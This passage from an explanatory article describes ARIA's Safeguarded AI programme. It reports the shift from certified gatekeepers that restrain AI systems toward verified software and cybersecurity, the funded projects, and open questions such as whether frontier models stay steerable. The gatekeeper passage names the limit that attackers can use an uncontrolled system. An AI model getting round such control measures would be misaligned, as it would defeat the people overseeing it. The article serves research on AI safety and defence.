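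That matters because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI system behind it. If attackers can use a similar system without a gatekeeper, a certified controller on the island does not stop them from attacking the grid. Verified software in the grid's computers offers some protection no matter which AI system the attackers use.

The new thesis follows this reasoning. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, set it out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, having taken over from Dalrymple as programme director. She moves the £18 million to tooling and writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA argues that AI is making software flaws easier to find and exploit, and that defenders must secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one. Dalrymple adds that results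 come faster in information technology, and that DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can resist attack.

Cybersecurity also avoids much of the modelling problem. In the 2024 paper's example of translating a program from C to Rust, the world model consists only of the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. But using a certified controller in a physical industry could have best answered the critics, and ARIA has given up the phase in which it planned to do this.

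Ammann wants an ambitious set of tools, including a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. A database would store the models and proofs, and accept a theorem only after checking it. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions in what AI agents produce. She lists several unsolved problems, including how to show an outsider that a proof belongs to a particular system and whether frontier models will remain steerable until 2030.

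The programme's published results so far are mostly foundational. The August 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. One active project, led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, develops a quantitative logic for verified machine learning. An application team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The team is still working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems that use these models.

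The cybersecurity work has only recently begun. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written within ARIA, announced £20 million for teams working in eight-week sprints, so they can adjust their goals as AI improves. By November 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.
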